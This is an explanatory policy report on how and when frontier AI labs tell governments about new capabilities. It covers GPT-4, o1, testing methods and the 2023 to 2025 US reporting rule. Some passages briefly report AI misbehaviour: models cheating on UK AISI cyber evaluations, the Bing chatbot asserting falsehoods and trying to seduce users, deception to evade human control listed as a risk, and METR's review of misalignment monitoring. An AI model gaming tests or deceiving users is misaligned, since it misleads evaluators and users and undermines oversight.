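# Telling governments about new AI capabilities before they are announced

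## What a capability milestone is and who learns of it first

Advance notice of AI capabilities means telling a government what a new AI model can do before the public hears of it. The notice would come from frontier developers, or labs, the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They would report capability milestones. A capability milestone is the point at which someone first finds that a model can do something important that earlier models could not, such as discovering serious software flaws unaided. Staff at the lab usually make that discovery, often weeks or months before officials hear of it. Economists call it information asymmetry when one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not. Since 2023 the United States, the European Union, Britain, California and New York have all tried to reduce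 this asymmetry through voluntary agreements, reporting duties and testing programmes.

### One model, from training to release

Suppose a lab starts training a model in the first week of January. The dates are imaginary, but the order of events is roughly that of recent models.

Before the training run starts, the lab's leaders know how much computation they have bought and what they hope to get from it. A government could in principle know this too. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists current and upcoming training runs among the things developers could report to officials. In this example the lab reports nothing, and only the company and its suppliers know that the run exists.

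During training, engineers save and test copies of the unfinished model, called snapshots. In week 9, a snapshot solves several hacking exercises that the lab's previous model failed. A few dozen people see the score. Real cases can begin much like this. In April 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is the long technical document that accompanies a model). Anthropic wrote in it that early indications in training had pointed to very strong general capabilities.

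In week 12 the lab opens the model to its own staff. This is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not outsiders ever get access. Many employees now have some idea of what the model can do, and they may be using a more powerful version than any customer will get. Kwon and Casper (2026) write in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. A lab can also connect an internal model to its private code or let it launch training runs. Outsiders notice little of this, Kwon and Casper explain, because a model in internal use generates none of the user reports, press coverage, academic analysis and scrutiny from competitors that a product on the market does. A regulator therefore finds out only if the company chooses to tell it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo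 and colleagues (2025) expected the most advanced systems always to be deployed internally first, and thought that some might never leave the company.

A lab takes several weeks to turn a model it uses internally into a product. Engineers spend that time training the model to refuse harmful requests, building systems that make it cheaper to run and improving its performance on important tasks, according to *Under the Radar*, a 2026 paper from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative US think tank. Meanwhile, in week 15, the lab's testers confirm that the model can find and exploit serious flaws on its own. In week 16 the lab briefs the government, giving officials at a testing agency access to the model and a handful of people at the White House a summary. Legislators and officials in most other departments still know nothing about it.

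In week 20 the lab announces the model and gives a few selected companies access. General release follows in week 28. An announcement is the first public statement that a model or capability exists, and release is the start of outside access. The two often happen on the same day, but OpenAI announced its o3 model four months before releasing it. After the announcement the public knows what the lab has decided to publish, but independent researchers can check it only after release. A member of Congress learns in week 20 of an ability that engineers first saw signs of in week 9, and cannot easily find out how long the lab had known.

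Some models are never announced. The America First Policy Institute gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a company started by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. It has never released a model, and the institute writes that the US government has no visibility into the company.

### How a dangerous-capability test works

Evaluators use three main methods to find out whether a model could help someone do serious harm, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Automated assessments have the model answer questions or carry out tasks. In red-teaming, experts try to get the model to give dangerous help. Human uplift trials compare people with and without access to the model.

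Hacking suits automated testing well because a computer can check whether an attack worked. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests AI models, described its method in a May 2026 post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The institute has a set of self-contained tasks, each with a weakness to find and exploit, and measures each task's length by the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Evaluators run a model on the whole set and calculate the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes. A harder test, the cyber range, is a simulated company network in which the model starts with a foothold inside and must string together a long attack (32 steps in one case). Nobody defends these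 networks, so completing one does not show that a model could break into a well-run bank.

Testing for chemical and biological weapons capabilities is more awkward, since nobody can responsibly let people make a weapon to see whether a model helps. Evaluators instead look for uplift, the help a model gives people beyond what they already know. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one such test, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the US Commerce Department's AI testing office. Scale tried it on about 30 models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, while the best answered about two thirds. Scale keeps the questions private because a model trained on them can score well without having the underlying ability. Such tests don't show whether a beginner could act on the answers. Uplift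 trials come closer to measuring that. In one from March 2026, researchers from Scale, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley gave novices access to several leading models and compared their performance on biosecurity knowledge tasks with that of novices who had only ordinary internet search.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which a company or a law requires some action. A test score becomes a finding only when someone compares it with a threshold. Labs also watch for precursory capabilities, which are lesser abilities that signal a dangerous one may follow. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), from researchers at Amazon, recommends keeping preliminary screening signals clearly separate from confirmed determinations of risk, and fixing thresholds before testing. A company that sets a threshold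 after seeing the score can set it above that score.

Even with good tests, a lab learns only gradually what its model can do. Results depend on how much text the model may process during a test. UK AISI limits most of its cyber tests to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and reports that results at this limit understate what models can do. It allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, and performance would probably still improve with more. Results also depend on the version of the model. UK AISI tested one snapshot of a model before its announcement and later received a newer one, which completed a range that no model had completed before. The best models now get nearly perfect scores on the institute's longest tasks, so those tasks can no longer measure their full ability. High scores can also be misleading. In July 2026, AISI reported that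 it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Labs also have trouble measuring what their models can do. Anthropic admitted in its April 2026 system card that, late in its evaluations, it had discovered oversights that put it at risk of underestimating its models. Because many of its objectively scored tests were too easy, it relied more on trends and on reports from employees who used the model, which it described as "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable". The company therefore learns what a model can do partly from employees' ordinary use, and this learning does not end on a set test date.

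This matters for any rule that requires a lab to report what it "knows". The lab in the example had a surprising score in week 9, a growing number of staff anecdotes from week 12 and a confirmed result in week 15. If a rule requires a report at the first surprise, reports will come early but many will be false alarms. Waiting for confirmation will make reports more reliable, but they might come too late to be of much use, and companies will have some reason to confirm slowly. Official practice is unsettled. NIST, the US standards agency, is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for evaluating uplift.

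### Three gaps between labs and policymakers

At least three information gaps separate senior lab staff from policymakers, though people often speak of them as one. Advance notice closes some of these gaps better than others.

One gap is in facts about models that already exist. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) describes critical information about frontier capabilities as "siloed in private companies". The paper *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that existing rules touch on internal models without specifying what developers should disclose about them. Notice helps most with this gap, because developers can simply tell the government what they know. Buck observes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a 2026 post on the blog of the safety group Redwood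 Research, that even employees learn secrets only about their own company, and not all of those, because labs restrict access to some projects. An agency that received notices from every lab might therefore know more about the frontier as a whole than anyone at a single lab.

Lab staff and outsiders may also expect different things from future models, because lab staff see unpublished research that bears on the pace of progress. Buck's example is the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, rules for getting the most out of a given amount of training computation, which people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew before Google DeepMind published them. But lab leaders have also shared their expectations publicly. Stix and colleagues collected a number of these in early 2025, including the forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most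 likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A legislator who read that forecast and took it for salesmanship had the information but didn't believe it. Insiders also get things wrong, and ChatGPT's reception surprised the people who had built it. A confidential test result may make a forecast easier to believe, but the forecast could still be wrong.

The remaining gap is the skill to interpret either. An official who reads that a model has an 80% success rate on 16-minute tasks needs to know what the tasks were, how many tokens the testers allowed and whether anyone was defending the network. Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient should have the security to protect what it receives, the technical competence to understand it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and the independence to respond impartially. They call this combination a new "muscle" that governments have yet to develop,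 and note that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address general-purpose models at all. Sending more reports to an office that cannot interpret them will not help, and might cause needless alarm.

### Who could receive the notice

The White House can put many agencies to work at once. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 30 days to strengthen the government's cyber defences. Security agencies could make the most direct use of a warning about hacking. The order has the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency work together on a clearinghouse to find software flaws, validate them and coordinate the patches. The NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official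 says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency also conducts espionage, so it could use a new way of breaking into computers as well as defend against it.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, could check a lab's results itself. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that by May 2026 the office had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that developers frequently gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none. It also convenes a task force of experts from more than ten agencies, by NIST's count. The office has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its current remit as covering voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified testing.

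Congress could question executives in closed session, pay for defences or write a law. UK AISI does much the same work as CAISI and reports its findings to British officials, though it too depends on labs cooperating voluntarily. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Kwon and Casper found that these rules require a detailed report when a lab puts a model on the market, but mainly a high-level safety framework for an internal model, so earlier notice would let the office ask questions sooner. Notice could also go to the public, which would let hospitals and software companies protect themselves and outside scientists dispute a lab's account, but criminals would read it too.

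The main argument for early notice is that it gives people time to prepare. Software makers need weeks to fix flaws before attackers can exploit them, and agencies need time to plan for emergencies. Government experts may also think of tests that the lab did not run, or have classified data that the lab lacks. Other dangerous industries already work this way. Kwon and Casper point out that US nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site, and that drug companies submit trial protocols and results before and during testing. A few weeks is long enough to patch many systems but far too short to pass a law, so legislators benefit more slowly, mostly by drafting rules around what models can do now instead of what they could do a year ago.

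But every new recipient is another place from which a rival company or a foreign intelligence service could steal the information. Testing and reporting take money and staff time, and may delay a product. Officials with early knowledge could also use it politically, by favouring a friendly company, pressuring an unfriendly one or hiding bad news. These worries had some basis in 2026. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) found technology companies and policy groups uneasy about how little their government was telling them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it. CSET, which favours more disclosure to government, warns that excessive secrecy could cause international mistrust. Good security can reduce the danger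 of leaks, but political misuse is harder to guard against because the secrecy that protects the lab also hides what officials do with its information.

### Trigger, timing, recipient and permitted use

How strong either case is depends on the design of the scheme. Four questions bring out the differences between one scheme and another:

- What event triggers the notice?
- When must the notice arrive, counted from that event or back from release?
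- Who receives it?
- What may the recipient do with it?

For the model that began training in January, the timing of a notice depends mostly on what triggers it. A compute threshold, which is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, could produce a notice before week 1, because the lab knows in advance how much computation it plans to use. That notice would not cover the model's hacking ability, which nobody would know yet. A capability threshold would produce a notice in week 9 if a first signal counts, or in week 15 if only a confirmed result does. A report due at the end of each quarter would arrive around week 13. Executive Order 14409 bases its timing on the release date. It invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners get it, which here means from about week 16. It applies only to a "covered frontier model",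 one whose cyber abilities pass a threshold that officials set through a classified process. The America First Policy Institute objects that this early access covers only models that a lab plans to release, so a lab could use a stronger one internally without the government learning of it.

What a government may do with a lab's report ranges from reading a summary to testing the model, warning the owners of vulnerable systems, or delaying a release. Executive Order 14409 provides for testing and for help in choosing the first outside users, under rules on confidentiality and intellectual property. It expressly creates no power to require a licence. How a lab expects its report to be used will also affect what it includes. The lab has good reason to describe a dangerous ability fully if it expects help with patching, but as narrowly as the rules allow if it expects a ban.

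## GPT-4 and o1: what OpenAI knew months before the public

Two OpenAI models are the usual examples of a long gap between discovery and announcement. Buck counts about seven months for GPT-4, announced in mid-March 2023, and ten months for o1, the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering, released in September 2024. OpenAI's own documents support the GPT-4 count well, but the o1 count is less reliable because it starts from an early research result that was far less capable than the finished model.

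### GPT-4

Buck counts from the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. For GPT-4, that stage ended around August 2022. OpenAI gave a slightly longer figure in its paper on the model, quoted on a reference page titled *GPT-4*, saying it spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before launch. Stix and colleagues, who also rely on an OpenAI document, say the model was available inside the company for six months. The figures are consistent if safety work began as soon as pretraining ended and wider staff access came some weeks later. Part of the difference may also be rounding.

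A pretrained model still needs a lot of work before it can be sold, though. Microsoft put an early version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine about five weeks before OpenAI announced the model, and confirmed this only afterwards, as Fortune (2023) reported. The Bing chatbot sometimes insisted that false information was correct, or tried to seduce users into leaving their spouses. So about six months after pretraining, the companies still had trouble controlling the model, and OpenAI probably could not have sold a well-behaved version in the autumn of 2022. But it could have told a government about GPT-4 then, because a briefing needs only a working model and some test results. Officials don't have to wait while a company spends months making the model presentable.

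Microsoft also released GPT-4 in Bing before OpenAI announced the model, the reverse of the usual order. For five weeks, anyone in the preview could try GPT-4's abilities without official word that they came from a new model.

### o1

The ten months for o1 run from November 2023, when Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q-Star. Rumours of a breakthrough were already going round the company in the days before its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, whom it soon reinstated. The day before his dismissal, Altman told a conference that in the "last couple of weeks" he had been in the room as the company pushed "the frontier of discovery forward", according to Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024). Two researchers, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, had built a model that solved maths problems, and it alarmed some colleagues who worked on safety, according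 to press excerpts in *OpenAI shows Strawberry to feds*.

That model was not yet o1. Reuters described its maths as grade-school level, a detail that Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q\* project* repeated at the time. OpenAI (2024) reported in September that its reasoning model had solved 83% of the problems in a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad, against 13% for its general model GPT-4o. Someone who had seen Q-Star in November 2023 would have had good reason to expect fast progress in maths, but could not have known those scores. In the previous section's terms, Q-Star was closer to a precursory capability than to the milestone itself.

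The people who built o1 became convinced at some point in between. Hunter Lightman, one of them, described the moment in Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. The team had trained a model with the new method, and it beat all their earlier systems on maths tests. When it got stuck, it wrote that it had gone wrong and tried another route, which Lightman had not expected a language model to do. Brown said he became convinced at about the same time, but neither gave a date.

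In July 2024, OpenAI's leaders told a company meeting that their systems were "on the cusp" of human-level problem-solving, according to a Bloomberg report that Axios summarised. That meeting was two months before o1's release. Two months is probably too short an estimate of how long OpenAI knew, since its leaders are unlikely to have announced a result to the whole company on the day they first saw it, but ten months looks too long. The count could also start much earlier, since Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the company began developing the idea of reasoning in 2021. An honest company could choose any of these dates as the moment of discovery.

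The gap between what OpenAI knew and what the public knew persisted even after release. OpenAI announced and released o1-preview on the same day, 12 September 2024, but it was already publishing test results for an update still in development. It released the full o1 on 5 December. Internally, OpenAI was using a larger version of the system to produce training data for its next flagship model, while preparing a smaller, simplified version for the chatbot.

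### What officials saw early

Some officials knew about both models before the public did. According to the New York Times story *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda*, Altman previewed GPT-4 to members of Congress at an off-the-record Aspen Institute breakfast in January 2023 and told them that OpenAI had built it with better security features. This was about two months before the announcement and roughly five months after pretraining ended.

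OpenAI had renamed Q-Star "Strawberry" by the summer of 2024. The Information reported in late August that Altman's team had demonstrated it to American national security officials that summer, citing one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the meetings. If the report is right, those officials saw the technology at most about three months before o1-preview came out.

OpenAI gave early access to a research version of o1-preview to what were then the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) and the UK AI Safety Institute. The two institutes tested the full o1 together during a limited period before its December release. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) acknowledges these tests but leaves out the results. The US institute published an overview of them in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, along with a longer technical report.

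The best-known briefing, held in Washington on 30 January 2025, was something of an anticlimax. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had revealed the plan eleven days earlier and described an expected breakthrough in "Ph.D.-level super-agents". It also reported that some OpenAI staff had been telling friends they were both "jazzed and spooked" by recent progress. Altman met members of Congress, their staff and representatives of the new Trump administration, and Kevin Weil, the company's product chief, was due to give an off-the-record demonstration. OpenAI announced at the same meeting that it would put its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

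Weil showed the officials Deep Research, a tool that searches the internet and writes reports. He asked it to prepare a Senate staff member for an imaginary hearing on Albert Einstein's nomination as energy secretary, and it produced a profile of Einstein and five questions to ask him, according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI unveils AI tool that can do research online*. Weil said that in five to 30 minutes the tool could do work that might take a person from 30 minutes to 30 days. The public got it three days later, on 2 February, the date of OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025). The tool ran on o3, a model OpenAI had already announced.

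Oren Cass, chief economist at the conservative think tank American Compass, attended the preview. *Sam Altman's changing pitch to Washington* (2025) quotes him calling it a "wholly unimpressive preview" of technology that other labs seemed to have demonstrated already. Cass did not admire OpenAI's policy ideas, but he seems to have been largely right here. Three days' notice is too short for officials to prepare for any product, and this one required little preparation.

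Axios' *AI+* (2025) described the event as the first time OpenAI had previewed new technology for US officials before release. The 2023 breakfast, the reported Strawberry meetings and the institutes' tests all contradict this claim.

| Occasion | What prompted it | How early | Who received it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast, January 2023 | An invitation to speak | About two months before GPT-4's announcement | Members of Congress | Ask questions, off the record |
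| Strawberry demonstrations, summer 2024 | Apparently OpenAI's own choice | At most about three months before o1-preview | National security officials | Not publicly known |
| Institute tests, 2024 | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI | Before the releases of o1-preview and o1 | US and British government testers | Run their own tests and, for o1, publish findings |
| Washington briefing, January 2025 | A coming product launch | Three days before Deep Research | Congress and the administration | Watch a demonstration, off the record |

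No law set the timing of these disclosures, so OpenAI decided whom to tell and when. It also decided what to show in the demonstrations, whereas the institutes could choose their own questions. A politician who watches an example the company chose learns that the model can do that one thing, but learns little about how often it fails or what else it can do.

### Has competition closed the gap?

Buck thinks the period of long delays has ended. After ChatGPT, OpenAI had a comfortable lead and could wait seven months to release a model. Its rivals have since caught up, and a lab that waited that long now would lose customers. Buck notes that even when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it published test results a month after internal deployment began.

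Buck estimates that working at a leading lab in 2026 gives about 2.5 months of foresight. By this he means that someone trying to make AI go well would find a lab's private information about as useful as everything public or semi-public, including rumours, from 2.5 months in the future. Lab employees he asked gave a similar median answer, though he would like to see a proper survey. The estimate probably understates how far behind policymakers are, because Buck constantly talks to lab researchers and hears a good deal of gossip, and few legislators do. The estimate also covers much more than capabilities, since Buck thinks insiders' most important advantage is knowing how companies train models to behave safely.

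Some of what insiders learn early is disappointing. Buck believes that OpenAI staff knew well before outsiders that simply scaling up one promising training method for AI agents would not bring massive gains. A government that hears only about milestones will miss such disappointments and may overestimate the pace of progress.

Stix and colleagues, writing in April 2025, expected the gap to grow, mainly for financial reasons. An AI company's scarcest and most expensive workers are its own researchers, and a model that could do their jobs might turn a staff of hundreds into the equivalent of tens of millions. That could be worth far more than licence fees from customers. They also think that a company expecting a "winner takes all" market has reason to keep its best model away from competitors, who could use it to catch up, and to say little about it so that those competitors don't speed up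 their own work.

Their evidence that this had begun by 2025 is thin, as they partly admit. None of their examples involves a company keeping its best model private because internal use paid better than sales. Besides GPT-4, they cite an Anthropic employee's statement that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's launch. They also mention Voice Engine, a speech system that OpenAI finished in late 2022 and made public in early 2024, but they say OpenAI held it back out of caution.

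The two sides disagree mainly about how soon internal use of a model will become worth more to a lab than early release. Stix and colleagues accept that labs were competing hard to release models when they wrote. Buck accepts that the trend could reverse if one company's AI systems sped up its research enough to give it a secure lead, and warns that labs may be most secretive just when outsiders most need information. On the evidence up to 2025, Buck's account of when models are released is more convincing, but it fits research methods less well. McGrew said in 2025 that people outside the leading labs were probably no longer seeing refinements in reasoning techniques, even though rival labs had reproduced the basic idea within months.

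Events in 2026 complicate both accounts. In late July, Altman's meetings at the White House and with the administration focused mainly on the abilities of Astra, OpenAI's next major model, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). OpenAI had not released Astra but said an internal version had already produced a series of research advances. Five weeks later, Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that the model was still unreleased and going through a voluntary government review. It was also the first model OpenAI had placed at its "critical" level for cyber capabilities, and the company's own rules require stronger safeguards before a model at that level is released.

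A powerful model was doing valuable research inside the company while customers waited, which fits the pattern Stix and colleagues describe. But OpenAI was advertising the model, so commercial secrecy doesn't seem to have been the reason for the delay. The government review may have contributed to it.

### What release dates leave out

This argument relies heavily on release dates, perhaps because they are easy to count, but they don't show what a company keeps back after it has announced a model. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of the section of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were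 not yet capable enough, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR's reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who read only the published report, even on the day it appeared, would therefore have thought too highly of the monitoring. This is one review of one company, and the private material changed METR's view of a safeguard but did not overturn its conclusion about risk. Still, it is unusually direct evidence that withheld details can matter to a competent reader, and a duty to notify officials that a model exists would not have supplied those details.

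In *The AI expectations gap*, a survey Anthropic published that same month, 91% of the company's staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. But when the company polled the two groups in August, they largely agreed about what AI could already do.

The survey can't show how much of the 52-point difference comes from secret knowledge. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to take a job at an AI lab, and those who answered the survey may differ from those who did not. Anthropic also compared its staff with the general public and not with policymakers, whose views could fall between those of the two groups or outside them. If officials also agree with lab staff about what AI can do now, telling them more about existing models might do little to change their forecasts. They might learn more from hearing why lab staff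 expect what they do.

### What a delay costs

A seven-month delay in learning about new capabilities was probably less serious in 2022 than it would be now. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR estimated in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes an expert, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. UK AISI's similar measure uses 80%. On a new, harder set of METR's tasks, which are largely software tasks, the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

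If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/3.6) over a delay of *d* months. Suppose an official believes that the best model can handle 27-hour tasks, and that this was true when the official last heard.

| Age of the official's information | Growth since then | Time horizon now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 33 hours |
| 2.5 months (Buck's estimate) | 1.6 times | 44 hours |
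| 3 months | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 7 months (as with GPT-4) | 3.85 times | 104 hours |

An official who is one month behind has a roughly correct picture, but an official who is seven months behind thinks the best system needs help after three or four working days, when it can often manage thirteen without help.

These numbers hold only if growth is smooth and unreleased models improve at the same rate as public ones. In practice, a lab's abilities jump when it finishes a new model, so an official might miss nothing in one month and a great deal in the next. The numbers also depend on the 3.6-month doubling time being exact. METR put the time horizon at about an hour in March 2025, and growth from there to 27 hours in 20 months implies a doubling time of roughly 4.2 months, although METR changed its tasks in between. At that rate, the time horizon would grow about 3.2 times during a seven-month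 delay. A time horizon four times as long does not make a model four times as dangerous. One also cannot apply a trend in software tasks directly to biology, or project it back to 2022 to work out how far ahead of public models GPT-4 was.

The most important assumption here is that the official expects nothing to change. Anyone who knows METR's trend can multiply today's level by 1.8 to roughly predict software abilities in three months, without hearing from any lab. Private notice is most useful when a model departs from the trend or has an ability that nobody was tracking. o1 was probably such a case, because its gains came from a new way of using computation that few people outside OpenAI had seen working.

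## The US reporting requirement of 2023 to 2025

US companies had a legal duty to report their most powerful AI models to the government during much of OpenAI's development of o1. President Biden created the duty in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In between, the Commerce Department carried out one compulsory survey and proposed a rule that would have made reporting quarterly. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI told the department about o1.

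### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing or showing an intent to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined these models mostly by what they could do. They were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Examples of these tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

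Companies had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the finished parameters that a thief would need to run a copy) and how they guarded them. They had to give the results of their red-team tests and explain what they had done in response. Until NIST issued guidance on testing, those results had to cover any tests the company had conducted on biological weapons, software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication, though Section 4.2 did not require a company to run such tests.

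Until Commerce set its own conditions, the order used compute thresholds to decide who had to report. The threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23, a thousandth as much, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone who acquired or owned a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total power. A cluster counted if it stood in a single data centre, had connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

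At that theoretical speed, a cluster would take 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the threshold for models. At 40% of that speed, it would take 29 days. Officials could therefore have used the cluster reports to see roughly who could train a reportable model within a month.

### The quarterly rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office best known for controlling exports, received the reports. In September 2024 it proposed a rule to make the reporting system permanent (Federal Register, 2024). A company would have to notify BIS if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, acquiring a large cluster, or planning to do either within six months. BIS raised the connection-speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second, dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre, and left biological models to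 a separate survey.

Notifications would be due by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. The April notification, for example, would cover plans up to 15 October. Each notification would identify only training runs and clusters. BIS would then send questions, though the proposal set no deadline for sending them. The company would have 30 days to answer, and its answers would include any test results. The questions would have to cover the topics in the order, but BIS could add others. A company would have 14 days to complete an answer and seven days to clarify one, though it could ask for longer to clarify.

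The law behind the rule forbids officials to publish what companies submit unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence. BIS planned to use the answers to judge whether the defence industry needed investment and whether developers had adequate safeguards against theft and misuse. The rule gave BIS no power to stop a training run or delay a release. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) quotes Saif Khan, a Commerce adviser, describing the requirement as "really just an information gathering exercise" and not an approval process.

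### A discovery on 16 April

Suppose the rule is in force and a lab files its notification on 15 April. The next day, its testers find that the model it is still training can break into well-defended computer networks. Suppose also that BIS always takes a week to send its questions, and that the lab uses all the time it is allowed.

| Date | Event | What BIS learns |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Lab files its notification | A large training run is under way |
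| 16 April | Lab discovers the ability | Nothing |
| 22 April | BIS sends questions | Nothing |
| 22 May | Lab's answers are due | The ability, if the answers cover April |
| 15 July | Lab files its next notification | Current and planned runs and clusters |
| 22 July | BIS sends questions | Nothing |
| 21 August | Lab's answers are due | The ability, if the lab left it out in May |

The government learns of the ability after 36 days in one case and 127 in the other. The proposal's wording allows either. BIS described the reports as covering activities during the quarter and plans for the following six months, so a lab might decide that a result from 16 April belonged in its July report. It might also argue that it owed no results for an unfinished model, because the rule covered the test results of a "developed" one. BIS could close both gaps by asking specifically for everything the lab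 had found up to the day it answered.

In the imaginary timetable from the opening section, eleven weeks passed between the first sign of a dangerous ability and the announcement, so the lab here would announce its model on 2 July. Under the faster reading, officials would have about six weeks' warning. Under the slower one, they would learn of the ability when the public did, seven weeks before the lab's answers were due. *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, a January 2024 article carried by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, suggested that the government should now get advance warning of AI breakthroughs. The rule would have given reliable warning of large training runs, which is useful for planning, but warning of a breakthrough would have depended on how its timing fell relative to the reporting deadlines.

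*Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) reports that Anthropic asked BIS for a slower schedule, with reports every six months and more time to answer questions. If the filing dates had been April and October, the slower reading would have postponed the answer to 21 November, a delay of about seven months, which is as long as the wait for GPT-4.

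Other commenters suggested ways for BIS to hear about new capabilities sooner. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, wanted a confidential channel for workers at AI companies, and IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* proposed a voluntary channel for both staff and outsiders. With either in place, an engineer could have written to BIS on 17 April. Palisade Research wanted officials to interview employees from several teams, and it wanted companies to forecast when dangerous capabilities would arrive.

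### What the government received

BIS sent its survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use models. In October, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that companies had told Commerce about their red-team test results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) repeats this almost word for word, so it is weak confirmation. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* describes the respondents as major AI developers and providers of computing power.

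So companies did send reports, and the reports covered the main subjects in the order. Little else about the reports is public. Officials did not name the companies or say how many had answered, which models the companies had tested or what they had found. There is also no public evidence that the reports changed any government decision, though secrecy could explain that. At a July 2024 Senate Banking Committee hearing, Thea Kendler, the official who later signed the proposed rule, described the bureau's surveys under the same law as "highly confidential and bespoke" (*Advancing National Security Through Export Controls*, 2026).

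In a 2024 public-records request titled *AI disclosures*, Holmes asked NIST for everything that Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and others had sent Commerce under section 4.2. NIST was not the best place to ask, since BIS had run the survey. The request's web page shows a short reply from NIST and no company filings.

BIS wrote in September 2024 that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so it is unclear why companies had reported test results by October. They may have tested unreleased models above the threshold, or the survey may have covered models below it. BIS also estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, a strangely wide range for an office that had surveyed the industry less than eight months earlier.

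Commerce had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order. Even if it had done so in December, only one quarterly date, 15 January, would have passed before the revocation. No company went through the quarterly cycle, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

### Was the legal basis sound?

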